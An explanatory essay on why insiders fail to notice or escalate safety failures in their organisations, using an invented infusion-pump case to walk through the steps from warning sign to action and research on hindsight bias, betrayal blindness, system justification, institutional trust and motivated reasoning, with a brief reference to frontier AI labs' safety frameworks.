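# Why insiders may fail to notice or act on safety failures in their own organisation

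## The steps between a warning sign and action

An insider is anyone who works in or for an organisation, from a night-shift technician to the chief executive, and can see things that outsiders cannot. A safety failure is a defect, breach or omission that exposes people to serious harm, even if no one has yet been harmed. Insiders are usually the first people able to spot such a failure, yet organisations do carry on with failures that some of their own people saw or could have seen. Psychologists, sociologists and management scholars have offered several explanations. People may depend on the organisation too heavily to see its faults, or benefit from believing that all is well. They may get used to departures from the rules, or know only a small part of the relevant facts. Some keep quiet or leave the matter to colleagues, while others speak up but nobody acts.

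The same question arises at frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each of these three has published a safety framework, a policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats the three policies as the most prominent of their kind. Much of the testing takes place inside the companies, so how well a framework works depends partly on what staff notice and report.

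### From sign to response

Six steps lie between a warning sign and a remedy, and the process can stop at any of them. In an invented case, an engineer works for a company that makes infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate. During an overnight test, one pump in a batch of forty delivers a double dose for eleven seconds and then corrects itself.

1. A sign reaches someone. The engineer can notice the double dose only if the full log comes to her. If a contractor runs the test and sends back averages, she has nothing to notice.
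2. She notices it. The log runs to thousands of lines, and she has opened it to look for a battery fault.
3. She reads it as a failure. Eleven odd seconds could mean a bad pump, but they could also mean a bad sensor on the test bench.
4. She takes it as hers to raise. Another team owns the dosing software and presumably has the same log.
5. She raises it. The launch is nine days away and her manager has asked for no more surprises.
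6. The organisation acts. Her manager may thank her warmly and put the problem on a list for the next version.

Registering a failure means noticing a warning sign (step two) and recognising it as a failure that matters (step three). Escalating (step five) means taking the problem to someone inside or outside the organisation who has the power to act on it.

The third step is easier where the organisation has decided in advance what counts as a failure. If the pump company has a written limit on dose errors, the engineer can compare her eleven seconds with it. In early 2025, Campos and colleagues criticised the AI labs' frameworks for lacking a well-defined risk tolerance, a stated level of risk that the company commits not to exceed. Without one, an employee with a worrying test result has to judge alone how serious it is.

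Research on whistleblowing deals mainly with the later steps. Near and Miceli's *Organizational Dissidence* (1985) defines whistleblowing as current or former members of an organisation disclosing illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under their employer's control to people or bodies that may be able to act on them. *The Sound of Silence*, by the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada, calls this perhaps the most frequently used definition. Near and Miceli divided the process into four decisions. The observer decides whether the activity is wrongful and then whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to stop the activity and whether to punish the person who reported it.

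Near and Miceli's model starts with someone who already believes there is evidence of wrongdoing, so it leaves out the engineer who never received the log or who mistook the double dose for a sensor fault. Escalation is also broader than whistleblowing as they define it. The engineer can escalate a concern that the pump is dangerous without thinking that anybody has behaved badly. A senior executive can escalate a problem too, whereas Near and Miceli reserve the word whistleblower for people who lack the authority to make the change themselves.

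### The arithmetic of the chain

If each of the six steps has an 80% chance of success, assuming that the steps before it have succeeded, the chance that one person carries a problem through all six is about 26% (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). A problem that depends on one person would therefore get lost about three times in four, even though each step usually works. The 80% is an illustration, and real rates surely vary from step to step.

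Because the chances multiply, one weak step can make action unlikely, and improving the other steps then helps little. Suppose the engineer's colleagues notice problems as often as before but raise them only 20% of the time. The overall chance of action drops from 26% to 6.6%. Training that made everyone notice every problem would raise it to only 8.2%, while getting people to speak up 80% of the time again would restore it to 26%.

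Having more people try to get a problem through makes success more likely, provided their chances are independent. If five people each have a 26% chance, all five fail with probability (1 − 0.26)⁵ ≈ 0.22, so at least one succeeds about 78% of the time.

This holds only if the five people are independent, meaning that one person's failure does not make another's more likely. Colleagues seldom are, because they read the same reports, take their cues from one another and face the same management. If the organisation would give all five the same answer at step six, the chance that at least one succeeds becomes 0.8 × [1 − (1 − 0.8⁵)⁵], or about 69%, and adding more reporters cannot raise it above 80%.

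| Who could raise the problem | Chance that it gets through |
|---|---|
| One person | 26% |
| Five people, independent at every step | 78% |
| Five people, independent until the organisation gives them all the same answer | 69% |
| Five people who always succeed or fail together | 26% |

The steps probably also affect one another. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey in which the US Merit Systems Protection Board asked federal employees what would most encourage them to report wrongdoing. About 80% put whether reporting would do any good among their two most important considerations, and about 40% chose protection from retaliation. An employer with a record of ignoring warnings at step six can therefore expect fewer people to reach step five.

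### Failure to notice, error, disagreement and cover-up

Suppose the pump goes on sale, a patient dies of an overdose, and investigators find the overnight log. They now know that there was a warning sign and that the company did nothing about it, but at least four different sequences of events could have led to that.

The engineer may have failed to notice. She had the log, and someone doing her job with ordinary care would have spotted the double dose, but she either overlooked it or didn't realise that it mattered.

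She may instead have made an honest error. In this version, she saw the double dose, swapped the sensor, ran the test fifty more times, found nothing and concluded that the sensor had been at fault. She was wrong, but she had taken the sign seriously and checked it sensibly.

Or she and her colleagues may have agreed on what the pump did but disagreed about whether the risk from such a rare, brief fault was tolerable in a machine that nurses check every hour. Neither side need be blind or dishonest for this to happen. Near and Miceli observe that such disputes can arise because the two sides apply different decision rules, or because one has information the other lacks.

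In a cover-up, someone notices the failure and hides it, for instance by deleting it from the log or leaving it out of a summary. A manager who arranges never to receive the logs is harder to classify, because deliberately avoiding knowledge resembles a cover-up even though the manager has nothing to hide yet.

An honest error can become a cover-up. If an engineer makes a mistake in March, buries the evidence in June, and someone dies in August, the death will not show when the cover-up began. Investigators can learn that only from records made at the time of what she wrote, what she checked and whom she told. The distinction also matters because the two problems need different remedies. Penalties for concealment don't help when an engineer has overlooked one line among thousands in a log, nor does a clearer log when a manager wants the line removed.

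### Judging people after the event

Investigators have to choose between these histories when they already know how the story ended, and that knowledge distorts their judgement in two ways.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was after learning that it happened. Kamin and Rachlinski (*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, 1995) tested its effect on judgements about a safety precaution. In their study, 76 Stanford students heard evidence about a city with a new drawbridge. In winter, ice and debris could lodge under the bridge and cause a flood, which an operator could prevent by raising the bridge. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1,000,000 of damage, so hiring one was worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a flood exceeded 10%. One group heard the case as a planning hearing, before any winter had passed. The rest heard it as a trial, after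 the city had gone without an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery.

Of the students who judged beforehand, 24% thought the city should hire the operator. Of those who knew about the flood, 57% thought the city should have hired one, although they were told to consider only what the city could have known when it decided. The judge also warned some of this second group about hindsight and asked them to imagine other ways that events could have gone. The warning made almost no difference, as 56% of those who heard it found against the city, compared with 58% of those who did not. The sample was small, and part of the gap between the students who judged beforehand and those who knew about the flood may come from the setting, since people are more inclined to assign blame at a trial than at a planning meeting. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises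 research in which professional judges who knew of the harm also thought it more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence.

Knowing the outcome also changes which facts look like warnings. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter wrote of the missed signs before Pearl Harbor, "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Fischhoff quotes her in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), for which he gave students a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57%. In a parallel group, a line about British officers learning caution after "sharp reverses" seemed more important to readers who believed the British had won than to readers who were given no outcome.

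The size of the effect is less certain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work, of which one succeeded and two failed. The successful one, with 890 participants, found a gap of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, studied 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference in their main comparisons, and a gap of only 0.12 when they pooled all the data. But decades of studies in medicine, law and other fields have found the bias in a wide variety of experimental and real-world settings, according to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025). The bias is therefore probably real, but its size in any one case is hard to predict.

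Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even when the odds are known and fixed. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked twenty students to rate a physician's decision to go ahead with a heart bypass for a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. The students knew the risk was 8% in both cases, so the drop cannot easily be explained by a change in how risky they thought the operation was.

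This result came from only twenty students, but it has held up well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. Even among the 44 participants who said that outcomes should not count, those who read about a success rated the decision higher than those who read about a failure.

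Baron and Hershey point out that a disaster is still reasonable grounds for suspecting a bad decision when nobody knows what the decision-maker knew. The patient's death is a good reason to open an inquiry into the pump, but it cannot establish what the engineer did wrong, if anything.

The fair test is what a person in that position could have known at the time. Courts aim for something similar in negligence cases. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* explains that jurors are meant to put themselves in the defendant's place at the time and judge how reasonable the conduct was. The test covers what ordinary checks would have revealed as well as what the person actually knew, so it does not excuse an engineer who had the log and never opened it.

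*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect on it, but that helping them reconstruct the earlier point of view might. Applying the test to the pump therefore means going back to the log as the engineer had it that morning and counting the other oddities in it, including those that led to no failure.

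## How depending on an organisation can hide its failures

An engineer may overlook a double dose in a log because they are tired or busy. Jennifer Freyd, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, has proposed that people can also miss such things because they depend on the person or organisation at fault. Her betrayal trauma theory, set out in 1996, began with the abuse of children by people close to them. She and others have since extended it to churches, universities, armies and workplaces.

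Smith and Freyd summarise the original theory in *Institutional Betrayal*. They argue that abuse by someone close does more harm than abuse by a stranger because it violates trust within a relationship the victim cannot do without. A child hurt by a stranger benefits from recognising the danger and keeping away, but a child hurt by a parent still needs that parent for food, shelter and affection, and may lose some of these by accusing or avoiding the parent. Not knowing about the abuse lets the child go on behaving in ways that keep the parent close.

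The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person depends on someone else, or on an institution, for something important.
2. A person who recognises a betrayal tends to confront the betrayer or to withdraw.
3. Confrontation and withdrawal both endanger the thing that the person depends on.
4. The person therefore stays wholly or partly unaware of the betrayal.

Freyd calls this unawareness betrayal blindness. It protects the relationship but leaves the victim exposed to abuse they do not see.

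Smith and Freyd apply the same reasoning to institutions. They define institutional betrayal as harm that an institution causes, by acting or failing to act, to someone who trusts or depends on it. Their main example is Lizzy Seeberg, a nineteen-year-old student who told the campus police at the University of Notre Dame that a football player had sexually assaulted her. She died by suicide ten days later. The police did not interview the player until two weeks after her report, and the university refused her parents access to the records of her complaint. In Smith and Freyd's terms, the delay was a betrayal by omission and the refusal a betrayal by commission.

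### Blindness, loyalty and looking away

Institutional betrayal is something an institution does, while betrayal blindness is a state of mind, and either can occur without the other. Seeberg's father spoke openly of a sense of betrayal, so the family suffered institutional betrayal without betrayal blindness. Smith and Freyd's questionnaire reflects this difference. It asks whether an institution did particular things, such as making an experience hard to report, covering it up or punishing the person for it, rather than whether the respondent felt betrayed, because people may differ in their ability to see such actions as betrayal.

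Loyalty, by contrast, can stop people from reporting a failure they have already noticed. Emma Barrett, a psychologist writing for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes it as staying true to a person, organisation or cause despite attractive alternatives, and defending its interests even at one's own expense. A loyal engineer can know exactly how bad the pump is and keep quiet for the company's sake.

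Deliberately looking away is closer to betrayal blindness, but a manager who arranges never to receive the test logs presumably suspects what is in them, whereas someone with betrayal blindness has no such plan. The distinction is hard to draw in practice, and Smith and Freyd do not always keep to it. They illustrate how people lose awareness of harmful practices with a bishop who protects his own standing among Catholics by relocating a priest accused of abuse rather than reporting him. But the bishop has to know about the accusation in order to move the priest, so his conduct looks much more like concealment.

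### Testing the argument

Smith and Freyd argue that people can depend on an institution without trusting it. For example, someone who expects the courts to dismiss her account of domestic violence may still need a court to grant her a divorce.

The claim that recognising a betrayal leads to confrontation or withdrawal is more doubtful, at least for adults. A small child may be unable to hide fear or anger from a parent, but an adult can know about a betrayal and stay friendly with the betrayer, which keeps the relationship safe without any blindness. Such an adult may stay silent because they have weighed the consequences of speaking up. Krakovsky (2015), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports a similar view from the Stanford sociologist Robb Willer. He thinks that people who put up with unfair treatment are probably guided mainly by a sober assessment of what might happen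 to them if they challenged their superiors.

A defender of Freyd could reply that pretending is hard. Barrett notes that keeping a difficult or embarrassing secret is stressful, and an engineer who thinks her company's pump may kill someone would be more comfortable in launch meetings without that thought. This is a plausible reason for not seeing a fault, but it keeps Freyd's conclusion while replacing her cause, the danger to the relationship, with the unpleasantness of knowing.

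The danger of reporting a failure depends on the institution. Smith and Freyd describe US veterans who reported sexual assault in the military and then faced questions about their sexual history, or charges for underage drinking or adultery. An engineer risks much less by reporting faults in a company that thanks its staff for finding them, and if Freyd is right, the engineer should also notice more of them.

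Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion needs a further step. People do not become unaware of something just because unawareness would be useful. Dependence can also make knowledge more valuable, since a patient connected to a pump has a better reason than anyone to find out that it is faulty. Self-deception also poses an old puzzle, because a person apparently has to take in a fact before keeping it out of mind for a reason.

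The puzzle is less serious if people miss failures because they avoid looking. An engineer who feels uneasy when she opens a log can close it again without knowing what it contains. Psychologists can test for this kind of avoidance more easily than for hidden, partial knowledge.

### Memory for abuse by carers

Freyd's first evidence concerned memories of childhood abuse. If dependence causes blindness, adults abused by a carer in childhood should report more forgetting than those abused by a stranger. Smith and Freyd cite a 2001 study by Freyd, DePrince and Zurbriggen in support and say that people may be unable to remember the abuse at all. The study relied on people's own accounts of how well they had remembered the abuse over the years.

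Some memory researchers, including the Harvard psychologist Richard McNally, have disputed this evidence. Going years without thinking about an event is different from being unable to recall it, and people are poor judges of which happened to them. A young child may also not understand sexual abuse as abuse at the time. If so, the child had no sense of betrayal to suppress, and the memory may have faded as memories of other confusing events do.

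Freyd and her colleagues have replied that the theory is about unawareness in general and does not depend on repression or any other single way of forgetting. This answers the complaint about recall but makes the theory harder to refute, because forgetting an event, not dwelling on it and misunderstanding it can now all count in its favour. Comparing abuse by carers with abuse by strangers is still a fair test in principle, but the two probably differ in much besides dependence, such as the victim's age when the abuse starts, how long it lasts and whether the family ever discusses it. These influences are hard to separate using self-reports.

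The evidence on institutions has a different weakness. In Smith and Freyd's research, people who reported institutional betrayal around an unwanted sexual experience also had more anxiety and more dissociation (a sense of detachment from one's own thoughts or surroundings). Smith and Freyd also cite a 2007 study of female veterans in which those sexually assaulted in the military reported worse health than those assaulted only in civilian life, even after the researchers allowed for the number of assaults. Both results fit the claim that betrayal by an institution makes trauma worse, but they aren't evidence of blindness, because people have to be aware of what an institution did to report it on a questionnaire.

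### Experiments on dependence and trust

Laboratory experiments can test the effect of dependence more cleanly, because researchers can make some people feel more dependent than others and compare how they respond. Most of the relevant experiments come from system justification theory, which John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji introduced in 1994. Its central idea is that people want to see the social arrangements they live under as fair and legitimate. *System justification* (Friesen, Laurin and colleagues, 2018) describes a tendency to view the way things are as the way they should be. *Why Do People Defend Unjust, Inept, and Corrupt Systems?*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of another review, lists four conditions that encourage this tendency: a threat to the system, dependence on it, inability to escape it, and little personal control.

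In *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance* (2012), Shepherd and Kay proposed that dependence also discourages people from learning about problems. In their account, people who find an issue too complex to understand feel dependent on the government to handle it. This dependence leads them to trust the government more, so they avoid information that might disturb that trust. Shepherd and Kay ran five studies, each covering part or all of this sequence. In the table below, "SD" stands for standard deviations, which express the gap between two groups relative to the usual spread of answers.

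| Study | Participants | What varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 Canadian undergraduates | A simple or a jargon-filled description of two experimental energy sources | Trust in the government to manage them was 0.61 SD higher after the jargon |
| 2 | 46 undergraduates | A simple or a complex description of a biofuel | Perceived dependence on the government was 0.68 SD higher and trust 0.61 SD higher after the complex version |
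| 3 | 163 Americans | Participants' own view of how complex resource management is, and a text giving the US either 40 or 240 years of oil | People who found the subject complex were keener to avoid bad news about oil, but only if they had read the 40-year text |
| 4 | 197 Americans | A simple or a complex account of the economy | Among people whom the recession had hit hardest, avoidance of negative articles was 0.34 SD higher after the complex account |
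| 5 | 58 Canadians | A simple or a complex account of the economy | Dependence was 0.66 SD higher, trust 0.75 SD higher and the wish to avoid economic news 0.72 SD higher after the complex account |

Study 4 comes closest to measuring what people do. Participants saw the titles of nine articles and rated how much they would like to read each one, believing that their ratings would affect which one they might later receive. After reading the complex account, those hit hardest by the recession avoided negative and vague titles more, but not positive ones. Shepherd and Kay take this as a sign that people were protecting their faith in the government. Sixty-two other people had rated the titles beforehand and thought the negative ones most likely to challenge the idea that the government could manage the economy. But they rated the vague titles only slightly more likely to do so than the positive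 ones, so it is a little odd that participants avoided vague titles as much as negative ones, perhaps because they feared bad news in general.

The effects are also smaller than the word "ignorance" in the paper's title might suggest. In Study 5, participants' wish to avoid economic news averaged 2.40 on a seven-point scale after the simple account and 3.12 after the complex one. Both averages are below the midpoint of 4, so even the group given the complex account tended to want the news.

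A bigger problem is that Shepherd and Kay varied complexity but only measured dependence. Their experiments are evidence that complexity raises trust, but the evidence that dependence links the two is only correlational. A simpler explanation is that people sensibly leave subjects they cannot follow to those who can. Three of the five samples also had fewer than sixty people, and several results only just reached statistical significance. Such results often shrink or disappear when someone repeats the study.

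The findings best fit an insider who lacks knowledge that her colleagues have. If the engineer does not understand the pump's dosing software, she may feel she has to rely on the team that does, trust that team more as a result, and stop reading its reports. This can happen even if she is not afraid of losing her job.

Shepherd and Kay report that Kay and colleagues (2009) did vary dependence itself, by heightening people's sense of depending on their country or their university. People became more supportive of the funding decisions of whichever institution they felt more dependent on. Because their support matched the institution, it is less likely that the procedure had merely put them in an agreeable mood. In a further experiment, a stronger sense of dependence made people more willing to defend the demographic make-up of the body that governed them.

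In 2011, Jojanneke van der Toorn, Tom Tyler and Jost examined how depending on an authority affects people's view of it. Van der Toorn summarises their five studies in *The legitimation of inequality*. Three covered educational, political and legal settings. Two of these collected data at a single point in time, and the third questioned the same people more than once. The more people depended on an authority, the more they trusted it and deferred to it. The other two studies were experiments that raised or lowered dependence directly. Raising it made people see an authority as more legitimate and go along more readily with its further requests. Participants in the high-dependence group also judged their outcome to be more favourable, although both groups received the same one.

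That last result is the closest to betrayal blindness, because dependence changed how people saw the same event. If the finding carries over to the pump company, a dependent engineer might see a manager's promise to look at the double dose in the next version as a reasonable answer, while a less dependent engineer might see it as a brush-off.

### Evidence against the effect

In *Fairness matters when responding to disasters*, Mazepus and van Leeuwen (2019) found the opposite in a much larger experiment. They had 2,677 students in the Netherlands, France, Poland, Ukraine and Russia read a story in which a flood had struck the student's region and the government was deciding whom to help. In the high-dependence version, the flood had damaged the family's house and left them short of food and other essentials. In the low-dependence version, the family had lost only a car it used at weekends.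 The students then rated the government's legitimacy from 1 to 7.

Dependence lowered the average rating from 3.97 to 3.74. The effect was small, accounting for less than 1% of the variation in the ratings, and appeared in three of the five countries. By comparison, a fair distribution of aid raised the rating from 3.41 to 4.31. Dependence made a difference only when the student's family received no help; otherwise, students in the two versions rated the government about equally.

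Mazepus and van Leeuwen acknowledge that imagining a flood is different from living in dependence, and that some students may have expected an insurer to pay for the car. The two versions of their scenario also differed in how badly the family had suffered, so the students may have been reacting to the hardship. Even so, the result does not fit well with the idea that dependence generally raises trust. Mazepus and van Leeuwen suggest that the effect may not exist, or may be specific to North Americans, who took part in most of the studies that support it.

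A related claim in system justification theory is that disadvantaged people defend the social system more than others do. *Social inequality and the reduction of ideological dissonance*, in FORRT's atlas of replications, records one attempt to repeat this finding, by Brandt in 2013. In survey data from the United States and many other countries, Brandt found an average effect that was close to zero or ran the other way. Mazepus and van Leeuwen point out that Brandt used measures of social status such as income and education, whereas van der Toorn and her colleagues asked people how dependent they felt. A person on a low income may depend very little on the authority in question, so Brandt's result weakens the wider theory more than the claim about dependence.

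In other research on the wider theory, Kay and colleagues reported in 2005 that people react to a threat to their social system by judging victims in ways that justify the system. According to FORRT's *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification*, Kakimoto and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in two experiments in Japan and found it in neither.

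Dependence seems to raise trust sometimes, but not reliably. The effect probably depends largely on whether the authority delivers what people need from it. An employee who is paid every month may be more likely to develop trust than a flood victim who receives no help and so has an immediate grievance.

### When people trust too much

High trust has drawbacks, whatever produces it. Neal, Shockley and Schilke (2016), in *The "Dark Side" of Institutional Trust*, argue that researchers have focused on the benefits of trust and neglected what happens when an institution does not deserve it. People who trust highly are less likely to think critically or question assumptions, and highly trusted institutions face less monitoring. Neal and colleagues cite a 2011 study of firms and their suppliers in which performance suffered when the two sides had either too little or too much social capital, the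 value of good relationships.

Neal and colleagues report that people in long relationships put less thought into judging whether the other side is trustworthy, and may keep trusting it after a clear violation. One reason may be that a breach is hard to prove. A customer who receives a late delivery cannot easily tell whether the supplier was careless or unlucky, just as the engineer cannot easily tell a bad pump from a bad sensor. Someone who has had twenty good years with an organisation will tend to choose the innocent explanation.

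Confidence has a similar effect. Neal and colleagues describe research by Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) in which people found confident advisers more credible. People also made less effort to look up confident advisers' past errors when that information was hard or expensive to get. A software lead who presents test results confidently may therefore face fewer questions than a hesitant colleague with better results.

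Neal and colleagues use Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt, to show how an organisation can encourage undeserved trust. Enron advertised its managers' academic credentials, its innovative business model and its rising share price, but withheld information about many of its practices. Wall Street analysts saw one another recommending the shares and found it increasingly hard to argue against the company. These analysts were outsiders with far less access than Enron's own staff, so the case is only indirect evidence about insiders.

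Neal and colleagues suggest that excessive trust may be especially common among people who depend heavily on a powerful institution. They infer this from a 2015 study by Schilke, Reimann and Cook, in which people with little power in a relationship were more trusting than people with a lot. Given the results of the flood experiment, this is a reasonable guess at best. But most of the harms they describe do not depend on that guess being right. People trust a company partly to avoid having to check everything, and the checks that staff drop may be the ones that would have caught the double dose.

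### From victims to employees

An employee can depend on an employer for much more than money. Her visa may depend on her job, her closest friends may be colleagues, and she may see herself mainly as someone who builds medical pumps. Smith and Freyd observe that institutions where betrayal has occurred often have strict membership standards and great prestige, as do some employers. But most employees are far less dependent than a child, because they can save money, look for another job and see their friends outside work.

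Employees also differ from the victims in Freyd's theory, such as an abused child who goes on suffering abuse they fail to see, because the employees' failure to notice harms other people. If the engineer fails to see the double dose, the patients suffer. The patients depend on the pump, so the company betrays them, and the engineer is a witness. Smith and Freyd do extend protective unawareness to bystanders, but they also mention a simpler explanation for the same silence, that bystanders fear becoming the next target.

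This difference could make blindness either more or less likely. The engineer loses little by not seeing the fault, so even a mild wish to keep her job comfortable might be enough to stop her looking. But she also has less to ignore, because the company has not betrayed her, and she can believe both that it treats her well and that it has made a bad pump. In Shepherd and Kay's fourth study, among people who felt little affected by the recession, those who had read the complex account were more interested in the negative articles than those who had read the simple one.

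Some direct evidence comes from a nationally representative sample of American workers. In *A sense of powerlessness fosters system justification*, van der Toorn, Feinberg and colleagues (2015) found that workers who depended more on their job financially tended to see their supervisor as more legitimate. According to Krakovsky's account, the most dependent workers were also the most likely to call their manager fair and to agree that they were fairly paid. Shepherd and Kay cite a 2007 study in which people who felt dependent on a work partner trusted that partner more.

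These findings are correlations, and at least two other explanations fit them. People who think well of their boss may stay for years, take on a mortgage and become dependent as a result. Or dependent workers may be warier of criticising a manager, even in a survey, and their answers may reflect caution rather than their real opinions. The findings also may not extend to safety, because the questions were about pay and fairness, and an engineer who thinks her salary is fairer than it is can still spot a fault in a pump.

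Barrett suggests that employees and employers could miss signs that a colleague is a security threat because noticing them would disrupt relationships at work. She also describes an intelligence officer who overlooks signs that an informer is a double agent because the informer supplies good intelligence. She offers both as possibilities and has no data on how often they occur. In the second example, the officer depends on someone they manage. The head of a pump company may similarly rely on one gifted programmer and be slow to see that the programmer's work has gone wrong.

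A more direct experiment would give the same test log to engineers with many outside options and to engineers with few, and count how many in each group spotted the double dose. The engineers would have to know that nobody expected them to report anything, so that fear of speaking up could not affect their answers. If the engineers with few options still spotted it less often, after accounting for skill and experience, betrayal blindness would be a much stronger explanation of what happens at work.

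### An employee who could easily find another job

Suppose the engineer has a year's savings and three offers from other firms. If dependence is what hides failures, she should see this one clearly. Shepherd and Kay describe some supporting evidence, a 2010 study by Laurin, Shepherd and Kay in which people who read a reminder of how hard it was to leave a system became more forgiving of its faults and more critical of those who complained about them. People who know they can leave may be less forgiving.

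If she misses the fault anyway, a supporter of the theory can say that she depended on something no other firm could offer, such as her friends or her standing as one of the pump's designers. That may be true, but almost everyone depends on an employer for something, so an investigator who looks for a dependence after the event will nearly always find one. The explanation therefore needs independent evidence that the dependence was strong, for example that she had turned down better-paid work to stay with her team.

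Without such a sign, other explanations deserve more weight. She may have been looking for a battery fault, or she may own shares that will rise if the launch goes well, which would give her a stake in the pump's success even if she could easily leave the company.

Employees who can easily leave may still not act on a safety failure. An engineer with three job offers can notice a fault that endangers patients, think less of the company, and take one of the jobs without mentioning the fault. The company then loses the person who noticed, and the patients are no safer.

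### An employee with good reason to trust the employer

Suppose the engineer has watched her company find and fix faults for ten years. Because of that record, she puts the chance that a new pump has a dangerous defect at 1%. She sees an odd test result that is four times as likely to come from a defective pump as from a sound one. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the odds of a defect go from 1:99 to 4:99, so the chance rises to about 4%. A colleague who trusted the company less and started at 20% would now be at 50%. Only the colleague is alarmed, although both reasoned correctly from the same result.

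The trusting engineer is not blind in Freyd's sense. If the pump turns out to be dangerous, she has made an honest error, provided she did the checks her job required. Her trust makes her react later than her colleague does, but it also spares her many false alarms about sound pumps.

Trust that rests on good reasons should weaken as evidence against it builds up. Suppose the engineer starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the pump is defective. After five independent results, each four times as likely if the pump is defective than if it is sound, she should put the chance at about 91%. She can stay calm only by making a mistake. She might judge each result on its own, going back to 1% every time and blaming another bad sensor, so that her estimate never rises above 4%. Or she might trust the company so much that she stops opening the logs after the first result and never sees the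 other four.

Habit or overwork could cause either mistake as easily as dependence could. An investigator can at least find out which mistake the insider made, by checking whether she opened the later logs and whether her notes on the fifth odd result mention the other four.

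## How a stake in success shapes what people believe

An engineer who could easily leave her company may still own shares in it that will rise if its drug pump launches on time. If the pump's log shows a double dose, she has a reason to hope that a bad sensor was to blame, and that hope may affect how she reads the log. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants, usually without knowing it.

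In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) distinguished between reasoning with an accuracy goal, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, and reasoning with a directional goal, where they want a particular answer. Kunda argued that a directional goal works mainly by biasing the search through memory. The engineer looks for facts that would explain the double dose innocently, remembers three occasions when a bench sensor failed, and feels she has considered the matter fairly. She doesn't realise that she would have remembered other occasions if she had wanted a different answer.

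People cannot believe whatever they like, however. According to Kunda, they try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and if they can't, they accept the unwelcome conclusion. In one experiment she describes, researchers led some students to think that introversion helps people succeed academically and others to think that extraversion does. Extraverts in the first group rated themselves as less extraverted than extraverts in the second. But their memories limited how far their opinion of themselves could shift, so they still rated themselves as far more extraverted than the introverts rated themselves.

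A stake in success should therefore matter most when the evidence is ambiguous. An engineer could easily find an innocent explanation for eleven odd seconds in one pump out of forty, but would struggle to find one for a pump that doubled every dose. A written limit on dose errors also makes an innocent explanation harder to find, because the engineer would have to explain away the limit as well as the log.

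An insider may read the log closely and still reach the conclusion she wants. Kunda cites a 1976 study in which people watched a taped discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to their future date and remembered more about that person, but they also rated the person more favourably. Kunda argues that they wanted both to judge the person accurately and to like them, so they studied the person carefully but still leaned towards a favourable view.

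Critics in the 1970s objected that such results need not involve wishes. People may reach flattering conclusions because those conclusions fit what they already believe, just as an engineer who has had ten good years can reasonably give a pump the benefit of the doubt. Researchers can answer this objection by assigning the stakes at random. People with opposite stakes then start with the same beliefs on average, so any later difference must come from the stake.

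### Two sides of a simulated lawsuit

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues ran a bargaining experiment based on a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after a road accident. In each pair, one participant played the motorcyclist and the other played the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony and knew that the other had read them too. Each then guessed what a judge had awarded after reading the same material, and said what settlement would be fair. The pair had 30 minutes to agree on a payment. Every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in legal fees, and if they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

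In the early experiments, the motorcyclists' guesses at the award were on average almost twice as high as the drivers'. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, a set of lecture notes (Autor, 2006), describes the 1995 version, in which anyone who guessed within $5,000 of the true figure earned an extra dollar. The reward was small, but nobody gained by giving the experimenters an inflated guess, so the participants probably believed what they wrote.

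The 1995 version also tested when the bias arises, by telling some participants which side they were on before they read the testimony and the others only after they had read it and made their guesses. Failures to settle were more common among those who knew their side from the start. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely similar results. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, conclude from the whole series that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively, and that it causes negotiations to fail.

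Kunda reports an older finding that fits this timing. Telling people they would have to justify their judgements reduced several biases, but only if they were told before they saw the evidence. An engineer who already owns shares when she reads the log is therefore worse placed to judge it accurately than one who receives shares a month later.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) looked for a remedy in *Creating Convergence*. They simulated the lawsuit with 49 pairs of business students and asked the students in about half the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before making their guesses.

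| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average amount by which the motorcyclist's guess exceeded the driver's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

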